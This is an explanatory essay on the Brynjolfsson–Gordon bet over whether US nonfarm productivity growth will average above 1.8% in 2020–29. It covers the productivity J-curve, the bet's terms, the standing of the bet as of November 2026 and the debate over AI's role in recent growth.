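Evidence from firms supports the general idea of a delay between a technology's arrival and its benefits. About half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after engineers began adopting the form of alternating current suited to industrial motors. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the benefits of a firm's computer investments peaked after about seven years. Online shopping accounted for only 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was approaching 10% almost two decades later. Gordon uses this small share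 as evidence that the internet changed retail only modestly, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it to show how long such a change takes.

### The productivity J-curve

A delay would explain why productivity fails to rise at first. The productivity J-curve also suggests why measured productivity might fall or grow more slowly before it rises. Firms spend money on training, new procedures and reorganisation, but national statisticians rarely count this spending as investment. They count the hours that go into the work but leave out much of what it produces.

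Suppose a company has 100 employees, each producing goods worth $100 a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. The other 90 produce $9,000 a day, so measured output per employee falls from $100 to $90. If the redesign is worth what it costs, the company is also creating $1,000 of investment a day, and its true output per employee is still $100.

When the redesign is complete, all 100 employees return to making goods and each produces $105 a day. Measured productivity rises almost 17%, from $90 to $105, while true productivity has risen 5%. The statistics therefore understate growth during the investment and overstate it afterwards.

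TFP has an additional error, because the new procedures are a form of capital that statisticians do not subtract. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write the error in measured TFP growth as:

error = (income share of hidden capital × its growth) − (output share of hidden investment × its growth)

Early on, hidden investment grows very quickly, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later, the investment slows while the stock of hidden capital is still growing, and measured TFP growth becomes too high. In the paper's example of an invented economy, it is about 0.6 percentage points too low in the second year and 0.3 points too high in the sixth.

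The J-curve's actual effect on productivity statistics may be small. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate that spending on driverless cars, which came to $80 billion in 2014–17, could have lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. The J-curve also does not apply to all AI spending, since statisticians already count data centres and computer chips as investment.

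The theory is hard to test with national figures alone, because slow growth could mean that firms are still investing and fast growth could mean that their investment has begun to raise productivity. Either result could also have nothing to do with AI. A better test would measure firms' spending on reorganisation and check whether the firms that spend the most become more productive later.

### The terms of the bet

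Brynjolfsson and Gordon registered their wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in U.S. private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, which goes to charity.

Brynjolfsson argued that AI was a general-purpose technology that would affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, with benefits appearing after an initial delay. Gordon replied that productivity growth of 1.8% was out of line with the historical record. McAfee (2026) writes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Gordon pointed out growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. To win the bet, Brynjolfsson needed growth to rise more than 60% above that average.

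Chad Syverson, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, gives a higher baseline of about 1.5% growth for the 2010s in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. By his figure, an acceleration of only 20% would be enough. Neither McAfee nor Syverson explains the difference, but the choice of years probably accounts for much of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also gives 1.5%, but from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. That period includes the 2008–09 recession, when firms cut working hours faster than output fell, which raised output per hour. Growth of about 3.5% a year in 2008 and 2009, followed by 1.1% for ten years, would average 1.5%. Later revisions to the data may also have contributed to the difference.

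The 1.8% threshold also favours Brynjolfsson in one respect. The Bureau puts average productivity growth since 1947 at 2.1%, so he can win even if growth over the decade is slightly below that average.

### The score in November 2026

Brynjolfsson is ahead, but his lead is recent. In August 2025, investingLive (2025), a financial news site, reported that productivity growth since the end of 2019 had averaged exactly 1.8% a year. By March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average at 2.2%, partly because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, it reported average growth of 2.1% up to the second quarter of that year.

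The newest quarterly figure is stronger, with productivity growing at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Adding that quarter to the September figures gives an average of about 2.2%.

The last column of the table shows the highest average growth over the rest of the decade that would still let Gordon win.

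| Release | Latest quarter | Growth since the end of 2019 (% a year) | Gordon's limit for the remaining years (% a year) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| August 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| March 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2.2 | about 1.1 |

Brynjolfsson's threshold of 1.8% growth a year would raise productivity by 19.5% over the decade. By the third quarter of 2026, productivity had risen by about 15.5%. It would reach the threshold if it rose a further 3.5% over the remaining 13 quarters, or about 1.1% a year. To win, Gordon therefore needs growth to fall back to the rate he cited for the 2010s, or below it.

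Revisions could still move the limit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives productivity growth of 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The quarterly rates in the September and November releases imply only about 1.8%, so the Bureau must have revised some earlier figures. Quarterly growth is also erratic, ranging from −0.9% to 5.2% at annual rates in 2025.

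As of August 2026, before the strong third quarter, only 14 people had made forecasts on the site Metaculus, and they gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. His chances now look better, because even growth at the 2007–19 average of 1.5% would be enough for him to win.

### What caused the faster growth

In a February 2026 article in the *Financial Times*, Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". McAfee agrees and expects him to win the bet. Both men have a commercial interest in AI adoption because they and Daniel Rock co-founded Workhelix, which advises businesses on it.

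The figures published since then do not show a further acceleration. Productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024, 2.1% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Many more firms and workers used AI in 2026 than in 2024, so if the gains from AI were simply starting to appear in the data, growth might have risen instead of slowing. But the data are too volatile for three years of figures to rule out such gains.

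Syverson helped develop the J-curve but is more cautious than Brynjolfsson. He attributes the rise and fall in productivity early in the pandemic mostly to measurement error, caused partly by changes in who was working. He dates the lasting improvement to mid-2022, and productivity growth has averaged about 2.2% a year since then. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, and spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates as the pandemic eased, which could have moved workers into more productive firms. He concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause but may be contributing now.

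Syverson also checks whether productivity improved most in the industries that use AI most. He compares each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Industries that use more AI, such as finance and information, tended to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which uses little AI but improved a lot. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against excluding an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern. Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish whether AI caused the improvement or whether industries that were already improving adopted AI sooner.

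Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also find that the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread and probably has older causes. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

Rock offers a way to reconcile the harvest with this timing. He told McAfee that the AI now affecting productivity is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in national statistics. Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, so their findings do not contradict him. His explanation fits a long delay between invention and benefit, but he would need evidence that early adopters of machine learning account for the improvement since 2022. Gordon, by contrast, thought these older uses had gradual effects.

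The business cycle complicates all these comparisons. Firms often keep underused staff during a slump and work them harder in a recovery, which changes output per hour without any new technology. Carl Frey uses cyclically adjusted data in his 2026 argument that AI will struggle to match the computer boom, but the official figures that decide the bet include cyclical swings.

### Gordon's position since 2020

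In a 2022 working paper, Gordon and the economist Hassan Sayed attributed the productivity gains of the early pandemic mainly to service industries whose staff could work from home. They also argued that firms had laid off too many people in 2008–09, which raised productivity at the time but slowed its growth later, as firms rehired. This makes the 1.1% average of the 2010s partly a result of the recession before it, and so a less reliable baseline for the 2020s.

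In March 2025, Gordon was still sceptical about AI. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He expected AI to raise productivity, but by less than electricity or computers had. He called recent inventions such as smartphones minor compared with the replacement of horses by trucks and trains by aeroplanes. He also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of work to change the national figures much, the same limit that keeps Acemoglu's estimate low.

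Brynjolfsson cited his own research on customer-service staff, whose productivity rose by as much as 34% with an AI assistant. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity because people can use it without special equipment or skills. His argument and Gordon's are compatible, because a large gain in one occupation can have a small effect on the whole economy. Gordon added that he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

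### The bet and the great inventions

The result in 2029 will show who made the better forecast of productivity, but not how much AI contributed. Brynjolfsson could win with productivity growth of 2.1% a year, of which AI accounts for only 0.1 points, while Gordon could win with growth of 1.7%, of which AI accounts for 0.5 points. The data-centre boom could also raise labour productivity, and so help Brynjolfsson, before other firms find good uses for the computing power.

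The bet also covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of American GDP. Gordon (2018) measures productivity for the whole economy, including government and non-profit organisations. If the other 24% had no productivity growth at all, 1.8% growth in the businesses covered by the bet would mean only about 1.4% for the whole economy. That is close to the average from which Gordon starts his long-term forecast.

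A win for Brynjolfsson would not put AI among the great inventions. Growth of 1.8% a year raises productivity by about 20% in a decade, while the 2.82% that Gordon reports for 1920–70 raises it by 32%, and that pace lasted five decades. Even the current average of about 2.2% is below the 2.8% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for the 1995–2004 boom, and Gordon did not rank computers with electricity after that boom.
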